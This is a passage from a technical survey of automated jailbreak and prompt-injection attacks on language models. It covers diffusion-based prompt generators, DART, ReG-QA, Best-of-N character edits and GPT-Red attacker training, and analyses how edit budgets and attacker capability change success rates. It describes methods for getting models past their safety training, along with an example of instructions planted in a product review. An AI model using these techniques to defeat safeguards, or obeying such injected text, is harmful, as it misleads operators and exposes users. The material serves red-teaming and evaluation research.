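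An attacker trained on one target loses some of the generality that sampling from shared text was supposed to provide. Limbach and colleagues found that trained attackers transferred well between targets of similar robustness and less well between weak and strong ones. One exception was GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind an undisclosed content filter. Against it, an attacker trained on Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded on 92.5% of requests and one trained on GLM itself on 85%, with 128 attempts each.

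### Which diffusion models can work backwards

Lüdke and colleagues report that instruction-tuned diffusion models, which have had extra training to answer users, performed poorly as attackers, but they give no figures. They suggest that training a model to predict replies from prompts removes much of its ability to predict prompts from replies. They used base models, which have had only general training on text, and recommend that developers consider releasing only the instruction-tuned versions.

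They also argue that more training data makes a better attacker because it brings the model closer to the reference distribution. Dream, trained on 580 billion tokens, succeeded on 5% of requests against MixAT. LLaDA, with 2.3 trillion tokens, reached 80%, and LLaDA-MoE, with 20 trillion, reached 88%. The order fits the theory, but Dream began as an autoregressive model and received diffusion training later, which could explain most of its weakness. LLaDA-MoE had nearly nine times as much training data as LLaDA, but its success rate was only eight points higher.

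### No limit on distance from a seed

Nothing in this method keeps the new prompt close to an existing one, because the tester chooses the reply and the model writes the entire prompt from blanks. For the shop, it might produce a question about kettles, a magazine quiz or half of an advertisement, as long as the Heron reply could plausibly follow. In one printed example from the harmful requests, the new prompt asks for much less than the original. Lüdke and colleagues measured more variation among these prompts than among those of any other attack, but they do not report how similar the prompts are to the original requests.

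They tried fixing the beginning of the prompt and letting the model write the rest. This lowered success, and sometimes the model wrote a refusal straight after the fixed words. They explain that the fixed part rules out many prompts and makes the samples less varied. A tester who kept "Which of your kettles" and left the other words blank would have the same problem, but the paper gives no numbers for the size of the loss.

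The high success rates and the ability to edit a sentence in place come from different uses of a diffusion model. To get both, a tester could hide only a few words of a seed prompt and have the model fill them in, or sample many complete prompts and discard those that differ too much from the seed. Neither Lüdke and colleagues nor Limbach and colleagues report success rates under a limit on edit size.

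### Rewriting a seed with access to hidden states

Few researchers have used diffusion models to attack language models. In a 2026 survey, Alotaibi and Ahmed found four published papers on diffusion-based attacks against text and language models, compared with 18 against image classifiers. One of the four, *DiffusionAttacker* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), starts from a seed prompt. It trains a diffusion model on paraphrases and text reconstruction so that the model can rewrite a given prompt. The model works on continuous vectors and turns random noise into a new sentence step by step, guided by the seed.

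During the rewriting, a program repeatedly adjusts the unfinished sentence to reduce

$$L_c=\lambda\,L_{att}+\big(1-\cos(\mathrm{emb}(P'),\,\mathrm{emb}(P))\big)$$

where $P$ is the seed, $P'$ is the current rewrite and $\mathrm{emb}$ is the average embedding of a text's tokens. The attack loss $L_{att}$ comes from inside the target. Wang and colleagues found that the target's hidden states, the vectors it computes while reading, differ for harmful and harmless prompts. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The loss is low when the classifier takes a harmful rewrite for a harmless one.

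The similarity term penalizes loss of similarity but sets no limit on it. If $\lambda$ were 2, an edit that lowered the attack loss by 0.3 would improve the overall objective even if it reduced cosine similarity by 0.5. The average of fixed token embeddings also ignores word order, as Jaccard overlap does. GPT-4o separately assessed whether each reply was both harmful and matched the intent of the original request.

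The main obstacle for most testers is access, because the method needs the target's hidden states and gradients. Wang and colleagues say that it doesn't apply directly to black-box models. They propose using the rewritten prompts to strengthen other black-box attacks, which turns the rewriting into a transfer attack. Testers could use the method as designed on an open model they run themselves, but not on one they rent from a provider.

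### Choosing words with the target's probabilities

Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, need less access. Their gray-box attacker never sees the target's weights, but it does need the probabilities that the target gives to a chosen text. Its main goal is to make a chosen opening of the reply, $y_{\text{target}}$, as likely as possible, by minimising

$$L_{\text{victim}}(x)=-\log M(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)$$

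It also penalizes unnatural wording. The prompt starts as a row of blanks. At each step, the diffusion model suggests likely words for some of the positions. The target can't score a prompt with blanks, so the diffusion model first quickly drafts the missing words in each version. The program then keeps the best new word and discards the drafted words.

This feedback at every step answers a complaint that Turbal and colleagues make about the method of Lüdke and colleagues, namely that it gives the tester little control over the prompt and has to repeat the whole process many times. They compared the two on 48 JailbreakBench requests, with a one-hour limit per attack and the HarmBench judge:

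| Target | Greedy Coordinate Diffusion | Sampling from a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 29% |

In the original study, sampling from a reply succeeded on 100% of requests against Llama 3 8B. Turbal and colleagues used a different judge and a version of the target compressed to save memory. They also assessed only the prompts that each method selected, whereas the original study counted a success if any of 2,000 prompts worked. Their own method used two other models to help choose its final prompt from a pool of candidates. The ranking may well be right, but the size of the gap depends heavily on these choices. The Mistral result is also weak evidence about either attack, because that model already complied with 52% of the requests when asked directly.

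Their attacker uses an instruction-tuned version of Dream, the model family that did worst in Lüdke and colleagues' tests. The two findings are compatible, since suggesting words under constant feedback is a different task from guessing a whole prompt from its reply. But the findings weaken the case for releasing only instruction-tuned models as a safeguard.

Greedy Coordinate Diffusion has no limit on edit size either. It builds a new prompt from blanks and relies on instructions to the diffusion model to keep the original aim. Turbal and colleagues check whether the aim is kept by the quality of the target's replies, not the similarity of the prompts. The shop would therefore still have to measure how much the new question differs from the customer's.

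### How the mapping to text changes a risk estimate

Some attackers search among vectors of random numbers and convert each vector into a prompt. As with DART, the conversion affects which prompts they find. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of conversion matters for estimating how often a target fails. It studied very long replies, which waste computing power, rather than harmful content.

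Write $z$ for a vector drawn from a standard normal distribution, $h$ for the mapping to text and $r$ for the length of a reply. The estimated risk is

$$\Pr\big[\,r(M(h(z)))\ge\tau\,\big]$$

with $\tau$ set at 20,000 tokens. Such replies can be too rare to count directly. The program therefore keeps the 10% of vectors with the longest replies, explores near them, and repeats. If it does this twice and 4% of the third group reach the threshold, the estimate is $0.1\times0.1\times0.04$, or 0.0004.

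Al-Lawati and colleagues kept this search the same and changed only $h$. The older mapping multiplies $z$ by a random matrix and picks the nearest token for each position separately. The new one is a diffusion language model that turns the same kind of noise into English. On three of ten targets, the two estimates agreed within a factor of two. On the other seven they did not:

| Target | Random mapping | Diffusion model | Change |
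|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.012 | 14 times lower |
| Mistral 7B | 0.090 | 0.0021 | 43 times lower |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.0093 | 0.00039 | 24 times lower |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.0046 | 3 times lower |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.016 | at most 0.00001 | over 1,600 times lower |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.018 | 0.12 | 6 times higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00034 | 0.0037 | 11 times higher |

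The choice of mapping also changed the comparison between targets. With random mapping, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared about 40 times less likely than GPT-5.4 to produce an overlong reply, but with the diffusion model their rates were within a factor of 1.6 of each other.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain most of these shifts. Three runs with the diffusion model agreed within a factor of 1.5 on seven targets. But the random-mapping figures come from a single published run, and the smallest estimates are based on few distinct prompts. The random-mapping prompts were also shorter, at roughly 40 characters compared with 200 for the diffusion model, so naturalness may not be the only cause.

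The random mapping mostly produced strings of rare characters from several writing systems, which customers would hardly ever send. The diffusion model's prompts were in English but odd, with invented product names and unfinished sentences. A filter set to flag 1% of real user prompts flagged 68% of the diffusion model's prompts. Neither mapping provides a representative sample of customers' questions, which the shop would need to estimate how often customers would make its chatbot name a rival.

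## How attack success changes with edit size

A larger edit budget gives the attacker more prompts to choose from, so the shop's tester would expect to find more failures when the attacker may change half of a customer's question than when it may change one word. Real attackers sometimes find fewer failures with a larger budget, although the best possible attacker never would. Many of the extra failures that real attackers find with a larger budget have little to do with the customer's question.

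### The best achievable success rate

Let $\Theta(\epsilon)$ be the set of attackers that keep every altered prompt within distance $\epsilon$ of its seed, $S(\theta)$ the success rate of attacker $\theta$, and $S^*(\epsilon)$ the highest success rate in the set. If $\epsilon_1\le\epsilon_2$, then

$$\Theta(\epsilon_1)\subseteq\Theta(\epsilon_2)$$

$$S^*(\epsilon_1)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta(\epsilon_1)}S(\theta)\;\le\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta(\epsilon_2)}S(\theta)=S^*(\epsilon_2)$$

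Loosening the limit on edit size can't reduce the highest success rate any attacker can achieve, because an attacker that stays within the tighter limit also stays within the looser one. This assumes that the seeds, target, judge, distance measure and number of attempts stay the same.

Each seed has a failure distance, the distance to the nearest prompt that makes the target fail. If the attacker always found that prompt, its success rate at budget $\epsilon$ would be the share of seeds with a failure distance of at most $\epsilon$. Suppose the target fails on 4 of the shop's 200 questions as written, on 16 more after a change of one word, and on another 60 after a change of two or three words. The best achievable success rates are 2% with no changes, 10% with a budget of one word and 40% with a budget of three. A measured curve can be lower because it also depends on how well the attacker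 searches.

Leaving every seed alone satisfies any budget, so the best achievable rate is never below the rate for unaltered seeds.

### A looser limit with fewer successes

The rewriter that Nöther and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning often fell below even that minimum. The table shows the share of prompts that drew a toxic reply, for seeds taken from conversations written by human red-teamers.

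| Attacker | Limit | GPT2-alpaca | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered seeds) | no edits | 2.27% | 1.58% | 0.24% |
| Trained rewriter | cosine at least 0.9 | 1.88% | 1.37% | 0.05% |
| Trained rewriter | cosine at least 0.5 | 1.29% | 1.07% | 0.12% |
| Trained rewriter | cosine at least 0.25 | 0.59% | 0.85% | 0.07% |
| Zero-shot | none enforced | 1.83% | 1.71% | 0.83% |
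| Few-shot | none enforced | 1.71% | 1.98% | 0.68% |
| FLIRT | none enforced | 3.20% | 0.73% | 0.34% |
| DART | $\epsilon=0.1$ | 3.81% | 2.49% | 0.83% |
| DART | $\epsilon=0.5$ | 15.38% | 3.88% | 1.07% |
| DART | $\epsilon=2$ | 42.02% | 43.2% | 3.39% |

On GPT2-alpaca, the rewriter's success rate fell from 1.88% to 1.29% and then to 0.59% as the limit on edit size loosened. Nöther and colleagues don't state how many test prompts they used, but most of their percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 4,096. If the test set was that size, 77, 53 and 24 of the rewritten prompts succeeded, compared with 93 of the unaltered seeds. Such a large fall is unlikely to be due to which prompts happened to be in the test set, but the rewriter was trained only once at each limit.

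The rewriter improved at its training task, with its mean reward on GPT2-alpaca rising from −8.30 to −8.24 and then to −7.42. The reward is the average logit of the toxicity classifier, whereas the success rate counts only replies with a logit above 0. Moving a reply from −9 to −7 raises its probability of being toxic from about 0.01% to 0.09%, which increases the reward but not the number of successes. If 100 replies make that change while another drops from +2 to −7, the total reward rises by 191 and the number of successes falls by one.

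On Vicuna, too, the reward rose from −8.72 to −8.07 while the success rate fell. On Llama 2, the reward fell slightly, from −9.06 to −9.18, but that could be noise given how much the reward varied between training runs.

So measured success can fall either because the attacker searches badly or because it searches well for something other than what the tester counts. The proof applies to one quantity at a time and rules out neither cause. A tester can still keep the measured curve from falling by counting every success from a smaller budget, including the unaltered seeds, at all larger budgets. This takes extra queries, so any rival attacker in the comparison should get the same number of queries.

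### DART at three budgets

DART, which shifts the seed's embedding and turns the result back into text, succeeded more often with each larger edit budget on all three targets. It also did better than the other attackers at roughly similar distances from the seed. With $\epsilon=0.5$, its prompts had an average cosine similarity to the seed of 0.73 or 0.74, compared with 0.69 for the zero-shot rewrites. Its success rate was about eight times that of the zero-shot rewrites on GPT2-alpaca and a little over twice theirs on Vicuna. On Llama 2, the safest target, DART succeeded with 1.07% of its prompts (about 44), compared with 0.83% (about 34) for the zero-shot rewrites.

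Attack success rose most on Vicuna, from 3.88% at $\epsilon=0.5$ to 43.2% at $\epsilon=2$. A budget of 2 probably doesn't limit cosine similarity at all, so the last row for DART is close to an unconstrained search that starts from a seed. The few-shot attacker moved about as far from its seeds but succeeded on only 1.98% of prompts, so distance alone doesn't produce toxic replies.

### Counting only failures that keep the intent

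The last column shows the success rate multiplied by the intent retention, a rough estimate of how often DART found a failure while keeping the intent of the seed prompt. Nöther and colleagues report the two figures separately and did not calculate this product.

| Target | Budget $\epsilon$ | Success rate | Intent retention | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-alpaca | 0.1 | 3.81% | 92% | 3.5% |
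| GPT2-alpaca | 0.5 | 15.38% | 83% | 12.8% |
| GPT2-alpaca | 2 | 42.02% | 64% | 26.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.1 | 2.49% | 98% | 2.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.5 | 3.88% | 82% | 3.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2 | 43.2% | 53% | 22.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1 | 0.83% | 100% | 0.83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.5 | 1.07% | 84.1% | 0.90% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 3.39% | 39% | 1.3% |

On Vicuna, raising the budget from 0.1 to 2 multiplies the raw success rate by 17 and the adjusted rate by about 9. On Llama 2, the same increase quadruples the raw rate but raises the adjusted rate by only about 60%, so roughly four fifths of the apparent gain comes from replies that no longer concern the seed.

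The adjusted figures for Llama 2 correspond to about 34, 37 and 54 prompts. The difference between the first two is too small to be meaningful. The third is based on a hand-labelled sample of only about 100 replies, so the true retention could plausibly be between 29% and 49%, and the adjusted rate between about 1.0% and 1.7%. At 1.0%, there would be almost no gain.

The adjustment also narrows DART's lead over simple prompting on Llama 2. The zero-shot rewrites kept the intent in 96.7% of cases, so their adjusted success rate is 0.80%, compared with 0.90% for DART at $\epsilon=0.5$. On GPT2-alpaca, the trained rewriter's success rate falls more steeply after the adjustment, from 1.7% to 0.6% and then to 0.02%, or one prompt in 4,096.

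The proof doesn't guarantee that a real attacker's adjusted rate will rise with its budget. DART's reward depends on toxicity but not intent, so if two altered prompts are within the budget, training favours the one with the more toxic reply, even if the other would have stayed on topic. An attacker trained on both toxicity and intent might lose less at large budgets.

Drift can also make the success rate less reliable. *MIST* (2025) describes a jailbreak method with two variants. One often produced prompts that had drifted from the original meaning, and the target models answered many of these with harmless or off-topic text. A dictionary-based measure counted far more successes for this variant than a model-based judge did, which the paper attributes to false positives. Under the dictionary-based measure, a larger budget would appear to find more failures partly because it produced more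 irrelevant replies.

### Toxic prompts, old targets and a likely copying error

DART's edits made many of the prompts themselves offensive. In one printed example with $\epsilon=2$, DART turned a question about escaping from prison into a garbled passage about criminals and vomiting horses, and Vicuna repeated most of it. The classifier marks such a reply as toxic even though the target did little more than continue the text it received. Similarly, if the attacker turned the kettle question into "Is the Heron faster than your kettles?", the shop's chatbot might name the Heron only because the customer had.

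This probably affects the curve's shape as well as its height, because a larger edit budget leaves more room for offensive words. A simple control would be to score the altered prompts with the same classifier and report separately the failures whose prompts were clean. Nöther and colleagues do not appear to have done this. The hand-checked intent figures reduce the problem, but an offensive rewording of the seed prompt would still count as related to the seed.

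The target models are also old, since GPT2-alpaca builds on a model from 2019 and Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023. Attack success changed by far the least with edit size on the best-defended of the three, so it would be unwise to extrapolate from the steep rise on Vicuna to current models.

The harmless seeds come from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and drew almost no toxic replies when unaltered. DART's success rates at the three budgets were 0.22%, 8.03% and 34.9% on GPT2-alpaca, 0.46%, 3.10% and 45.1% on Vicuna, and 0.15%, 0.46% and 3.86% on Llama 2. An additional problem with these results is that the reported intent retention is identical for $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\epsilon=2$ on every target, at 64%, 28% and 37%.

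Three matches suggest a copying error. The printed 37.0% for Llama 2 also looks wrong, because a success rate of 0.46% would mean about 19 toxic replies, and no whole number out of 19 gives that percentage. The figures may therefore belong to $\epsilon=2$, where there were enough toxic replies to label 100. The same table contains other errors, including a mean logit of +8.82 for FLIRT on GPT2-alpaca, where only 0.12% of replies were toxic. If the 28% for Vicuna does belong to $\epsilon=2$, the adjusted rate there is about 12.6% instead of 45.1%. No reliable adjustment is possible for $\epsilon=0.5$.

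### Word swaps under stricter limits

Researchers ran into the same difficulty with earlier attacks that swapped words for synonyms to fool text classifiers. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two of these attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved a passage's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. In one example about a film, "riveting" became "baffling" and "romantic ride" became "sappy motorbike".

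"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" raised TextFooler's minimum similarity for swapped words and for whole sentences until people generally agreed that the meaning survived, and added a grammar checker. With the same search procedure, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Most of the earlier successes had depended on edits that readers would not accept as keeping the meaning.

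Strict limits on edit size made successful attacks much rarer but did not eliminate them. Some very small edits still worked. For example, changing "film" to "films" in a review that advised readers to skip the film changed the classifier's label from negative to positive.

The study also shows that a loose limit on edits can make an attacker look better than it is. TextFooler had the higher reported success rate, but it accepted a replacement word if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original, while GeneticAttack required 0.75. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's search did better. Comparisons between DART and other attackers need the same care, since average similarities of 0.73 for one method and 0.69 for another match only approximately.

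*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) used crowdworkers' judgements of word swaps to show that sentence similarity missed some changes of meaning in these older attacks too.

### Natural questions within a radius

ReG-QA, the method of Addepalli and colleagues, produces fluent questions that differ from the seed more than a paraphrase would. A model without safety training first writes several answers to the seed question. A second model then writes questions to fit each answer. For the kettle question, one answer might praise the Heron's blue casing and quiet boil, and the resulting question might be "Which blue kettle boils quickly without much noise?" The details carried over from the answer into the question make the unwanted reply more likely.

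Addepalli and colleagues measured how the success rate changes when they count only questions above a given cosine similarity to the seed. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the rate fell as this threshold rose. It was 93% to 99% without a threshold, depending on the settings, and still close to 80% at a threshold of 0.7. At thresholds of 0.7 and above, ReG-QA also succeeded much more often than plain paraphrasing.

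Addepalli and colleagues generated one pool of about 1,000 questions per seed and filtered it afterwards. Their attack success curve can't fall as the edit budget grows, because a looser filter keeps everything that a stricter one kept. DART required training a new attacker for each budget, so its curve could fall. A looser filter also gives the attacker more attempts. If 600 questions pass at a looser threshold and 50 at a stricter one, the attacker has twelve times as many chances at the looser threshold. Some of the apparent effect of edit size therefore comes from the extra attempts, and the published curve doesn't separate the two.

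The edit size an attack needs may depend on how well the target resists the unaltered request. GPT-4o resisted nearly all the unaltered requests. Against it, ReG-QA succeeded on 89% of requests, with an average of 36 successful questions per request, while paraphrasing succeeded on 67%, with an average of 22. Against the weaker Mistral 7B, paraphrasing found more successful questions than ReG-QA, 357 compared with 95.

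Addepalli and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the more robust models on these same requests. If so, safety training may protect the models against the exact wording and its closest variants, and an attacker would need larger edits to succeed. The success curve would then be flat near the seed and steeper further away. The explanation is plausible, but the two groups of models differ in many other ways.

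### Many attempts instead of larger edits

An attacker can also compensate for small edits by making more attempts. The program in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) randomly changes capital letters, shuffles letters inside words and alters a few characters. It keeps sending new versions until a judge finds a harmful reply or $N$ attempts run out. It might send the shop "WhICh of yuor kettles biols fastest?", which is six character edits from the seed and easy to read. On average, the edits are no larger at the ten-thousandth attempt than at the first.

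Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful replies to 0.6% of 159 harmful requests when asked each one once without edits. With random edits, attacks succeeded on 41% of the requests after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. The researchers read every reply the judge flagged, so false alarms inflate these figures less than in most studies. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

With 500 attempts each on three commercial models, edited prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as prompts repeated without changes. Small edits therefore matter, but reporting only their size would hide the difference between success rates of 41% and 78%. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes discounting each success by the number of steps the attack needed, because the ordinary success rate ignores them.

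Many of these successes are also unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful prompts another 100 times, the share of harmful replies averaged 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a chatbot samples its words, a prompt may therefore be neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, and the smallest edit that counts as a success depends on how often the tester requires a prompt to work.

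Hughes and colleagues found that success grew with the number of attempts roughly according to

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR})=a\,N^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a $b$ of about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts would nearly halve the left-hand side. Forecasts for 10,000 text attempts from the first 1,000 were wrong by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

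In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that a power law with a fixed exponent describes how the share of unbroken requests falls with the number of attempts, $N$. On two Qwen 2.5 models, a power law fitted to the first 100 attempts mispredicted this share at larger $N$ (up to 10,000) by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and judge. Biroli's alternative gives each request its own level of resistance. Attacks break the easy requests early and leave the harder ones, so the exponent changes as $N$ grows. This alternative predicted the later results much better, but Biroli tested it only on open models of moderate size.

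### When larger edits stop helping

Biroli also varied the size of the edits while keeping the number of attempts the same. The attacker added random noise to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, which requires white-box access. The target was Qwen 2.5 3B, tested on 100 harmful requests, with 50 noisy versions of each request and 100 replies per version. The success rate is for a single attempt on the median request.

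| Noise, relative to the smallest amount | Median success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 0.5% |
| 1.6 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 4.5% |
| 2.5 | 3.2% |
| 3.2 | 3.9% |

Doubling the noise raised the success rate about 45-fold, from 0.1% to 4.5%, and the rate levelled off with further increases. More attempts can make up for smaller edits. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 690 of them for a 50% chance of at least one success at the 0.1% rate, but only about 15 at the 4.5% rate.

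Biroli attributes the plateau to lost content, since heavy noise destroys much of the request and the replies become less coherent. The plateau does not contradict the proof, because the proof concerns the best prompt within a given distance and the experiment draws random prompts at roughly that distance. Heavy noise almost never produces a small edit, so the experiment leaves out most of the small edits that a real edit budget would allow.

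The size of the success rate is much less certain than its rise with noise. In Biroli's main experiment on the same model, the judge flagged 4.4% of replies, but people who checked a sample considered only 14% of the flagged replies harmful, which leaves about 0.6% of all replies. If incoherent replies cause more false alarms, the true success rate may fall at high noise levels even though the measured rate stays flat.

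Attack success can also change abruptly. On Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the noise by about 30% raised the median success rate from 0 to 18%. The DART experiments used three budgets, which would be too few to locate such a jump, so Vicuna's rise from 3.88% to 43.2% could have been gradual or could have happened mostly within a narrow range of budgets.

Attack success also changed unevenly with edit size on a newer commercial model. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) tests agents that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface. On financial tasks with GPT-4.1, attacks that inserted 200 characters succeeded 40% of the time. The rate rose with longer insertions up to a point, then fell back to 50% at 700 characters. *MCP-SafetyBench* attributes the drop to excess text that obscured the attack. This is weak evidence about rewording a user's question, because it covers one model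 in one domain and measures the length of inserted text, not its distance from a seed.

No one appears to have published a comparable curve for a frontier model released in 2026 under a strict limit on prompt edits, but the literature is large and it would be easy to miss one.

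## How the attacker's general capability affects success

The small rewriter that Nöther and colleagues trained may have failed because it was too weak. Studies with much more capable attackers show how much success depends on general ability, although these attackers had far more freedom to change their prompts.

### More than 600 pairs of models

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested attackers of many sizes and families on 29 targets. They removed the attackers' refusals and used four methods, including PAIR and TAP, in which a language model writes the prompts. The 2026 revision covers more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Capability here means the score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics.

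An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The paper gives the correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. Even at 0.84, the score would account for about 70% of the variation between attackers (0.84 squared). Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The evidence is weaker than the number of attacker-target pairs suggests, because each model appears in many pairs and models from one family share much of their training.

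Attack success also correlated with high scores on the social-science parts of the benchmark. Panfilov and colleagues link this to persuasion and want developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. The link is plausible for attacks that imitate human red-teamers. But a model that does well on psychology questions usually does well on other subjects too, so the correlation can't show that persuasion explains the success.

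### The capability gap

If $a$ is the attacker's score as a fraction of 1 and $t$ is the target's, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\mathrm{logit}(a)-\mathrm{logit}(t),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(x)=\log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable than the target. The logit scale gives more weight to differences near the top of the benchmark. Raising a score from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to its logit, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 1.21, because the first improvement removes a fifth of the remaining errors and the second removes two thirds.

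Panfilov and colleagues use the gap to predict success against a fixed target. Their median curve is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=1.73\,\delta-0.79$$

For two equally capable models, $\delta$ is 0 and the logit of the success rate is −0.79, or a success rate of about 31%. An attacker that scores 0.62 and a target that scores 0.80 have logits of 0.49 and 1.39, so $\delta$ is −0.90. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.34, or a success rate of about 9%. The table shows the curve's predictions for the same attacker against four targets.

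| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 68% |
| 0.62 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.80 | −0.90 | 9% |
| 0.90 | −1.71 | 2% |

An attacker would need a score of about 0.86 to succeed half the time against the target that scores 0.80, because the required gap is 0.79/1.73, or 0.46 in log-odds. An attack counts as successful if at least one of 25 attempts on a harmful request works, so a single prompt would succeed less often.

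The curve becomes hard to use as models approach a perfect score. In log-odds, the gap between 0.97 and 0.99 is 1.12, larger than the gap between 0.62 and 0.80. At that level, a few errors in the benchmark's answer key could change the predicted success rate considerably. The first version of the paper called the result a scaling law, but the revision calls it a scaling curve, a more modest name that suits the evidence better.

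### Writing better prompts or choosing between them

A study of automated attacks can use one judge during the attack, to score the target's replies and pick out promising prompts, and a separate judge afterwards, to decide which attacks count as successes. Panfilov and colleagues found that a more capable judge during the attack improved the choice of a single prompt but did not raise the success rate for the best of 25.

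Suppose the shop's attacker writes 25 versions of the kettle question and four of them make the chatbot name a rival. Under the best-of-25 rule, the attack succeeds no matter which version the judge picks. If the tester can submit only one version, picking at random succeeds 16% of the time, while a perfect judge always picks one that works.

A judge's scores can also guide the attacker's revisions, so a better judge might have led to better prompts. The best-of-25 rate did not rise, so this benefit was apparently small. The advantage of capable attackers seems to come from the prompts they write. A tester with a limited budget could pay for a strong attacker and use a cheap judge during the search, but would still need an accurate judge for the final count because false positives accumulate over many attempts.

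### Targets that don't fit the curve

Some early Llama models were much harder to break than their benchmark scores would suggest. Their developers had put a lot of work into safety training, which MMLU-Pro does not measure. Similarly, in DART's results, Vicuna 7B was much easier to break than Llama 2 7B, a model of the same size and period.

A target's general ability is a weak indicator of how well it resists attack. Conventional attacks were far less successful against the hardened versions of Llama 3 8B that Lüdke and colleagues attacked than against the standard model. Such hardening aims to preserve a model's general abilities, so the capability gap between attacker and target would hardly change even though the success rate fell.

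More capable targets may resist better because they recognise manipulation more easily, or because their developers also spent more on safety. Panfilov and colleagues compared existing models, and newer models tend to have both advantages, so it is difficult to separate the two explanations. The evidence about attackers is better because their scores can be compared on the same set of targets.

Panfilov and colleagues also infer that attackers of fixed ability, including people, may become ineffective against future models. Success rates for old human-written attacks have fallen to almost zero on some recent models. But replaying an old prompt is a transfer attack, and a person who can read the new model's replies and adapt might do better.

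### Small attackers trained for the task

Training can make up for an attacker model's limited general ability. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work of this kind, including RL-HAMMER (2025), which trained a small attacker by reinforcement learning and succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both leading models at the time. The training signal is only whether each attack worked, but the resulting attacks tend to be very similar, a weakness that Perez and colleagues had already seen in their trained attacker.

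The capability-gap curve predicts little chance of success for such an attacker, because the attacker was far less capable than its targets. The curve was derived from attackers using general-purpose methods, so it is best read as a forecast for attackers without special training, not as a limit on what a small model can learn to do.

RL-HAMMER also had a different task, prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the target reads while working for somebody else. For the shop, that material could be a product review containing instructions for the chatbot. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Some methods work for both, but Kurakin and colleagues call them fundamentally different problems, so success rates for one are a poor guide to success rates for the other.

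### GPT-Red

The clearest evidence that training matters separately from general ability comes from *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI took GPT-5.5, then its best model, and trained it further as an attacker, mainly for prompt injection. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, and it included ordinary tasks to preserve the model's other skills. The resulting model, GPT-Red, should therefore be close to GPT-5.5 in general ability, and the difference in their results is mostly due to the extra training.

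Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red as attackers on scenarios from a public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as the human competitors. It did better when it could query the target first, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries. In another test, the two attackers each worked through ten tasks against an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. GPT-5.5's safety training may sometimes have limited its attacks. If so, these comparisons exaggerate the benefit of training a model to attack. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

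An attacker's success depends on whether it can learn from each query, as well as on the number of queries. In a separate experiment, an untrained attacker made $N$ attempts either independently or in sequence, seeing the results of each before writing the next. Success rose with $N$ in both cases, but it was higher with sequential attempts, and the difference grew with $N$. The formula $1-(1-\alpha)^N$ assumes independent attempts, so it would understate the success of an attacker that learns from earlier ones.

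This experiment is close to the shop's situation. The target had an instruction from its developer, and the attacker wrote a message of lower authority to make the target break that instruction. However, the attacker had more than the black-box access a customer would have, because GPT-Red's test tool returned feedback from judges and the probabilities of the target's words along with its replies.

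### Attackers and defenders trained together

GPT-Red's training is a form of self-play in which the attacker and a defending model learn at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when it makes the defender fail, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered when the attacker found another.

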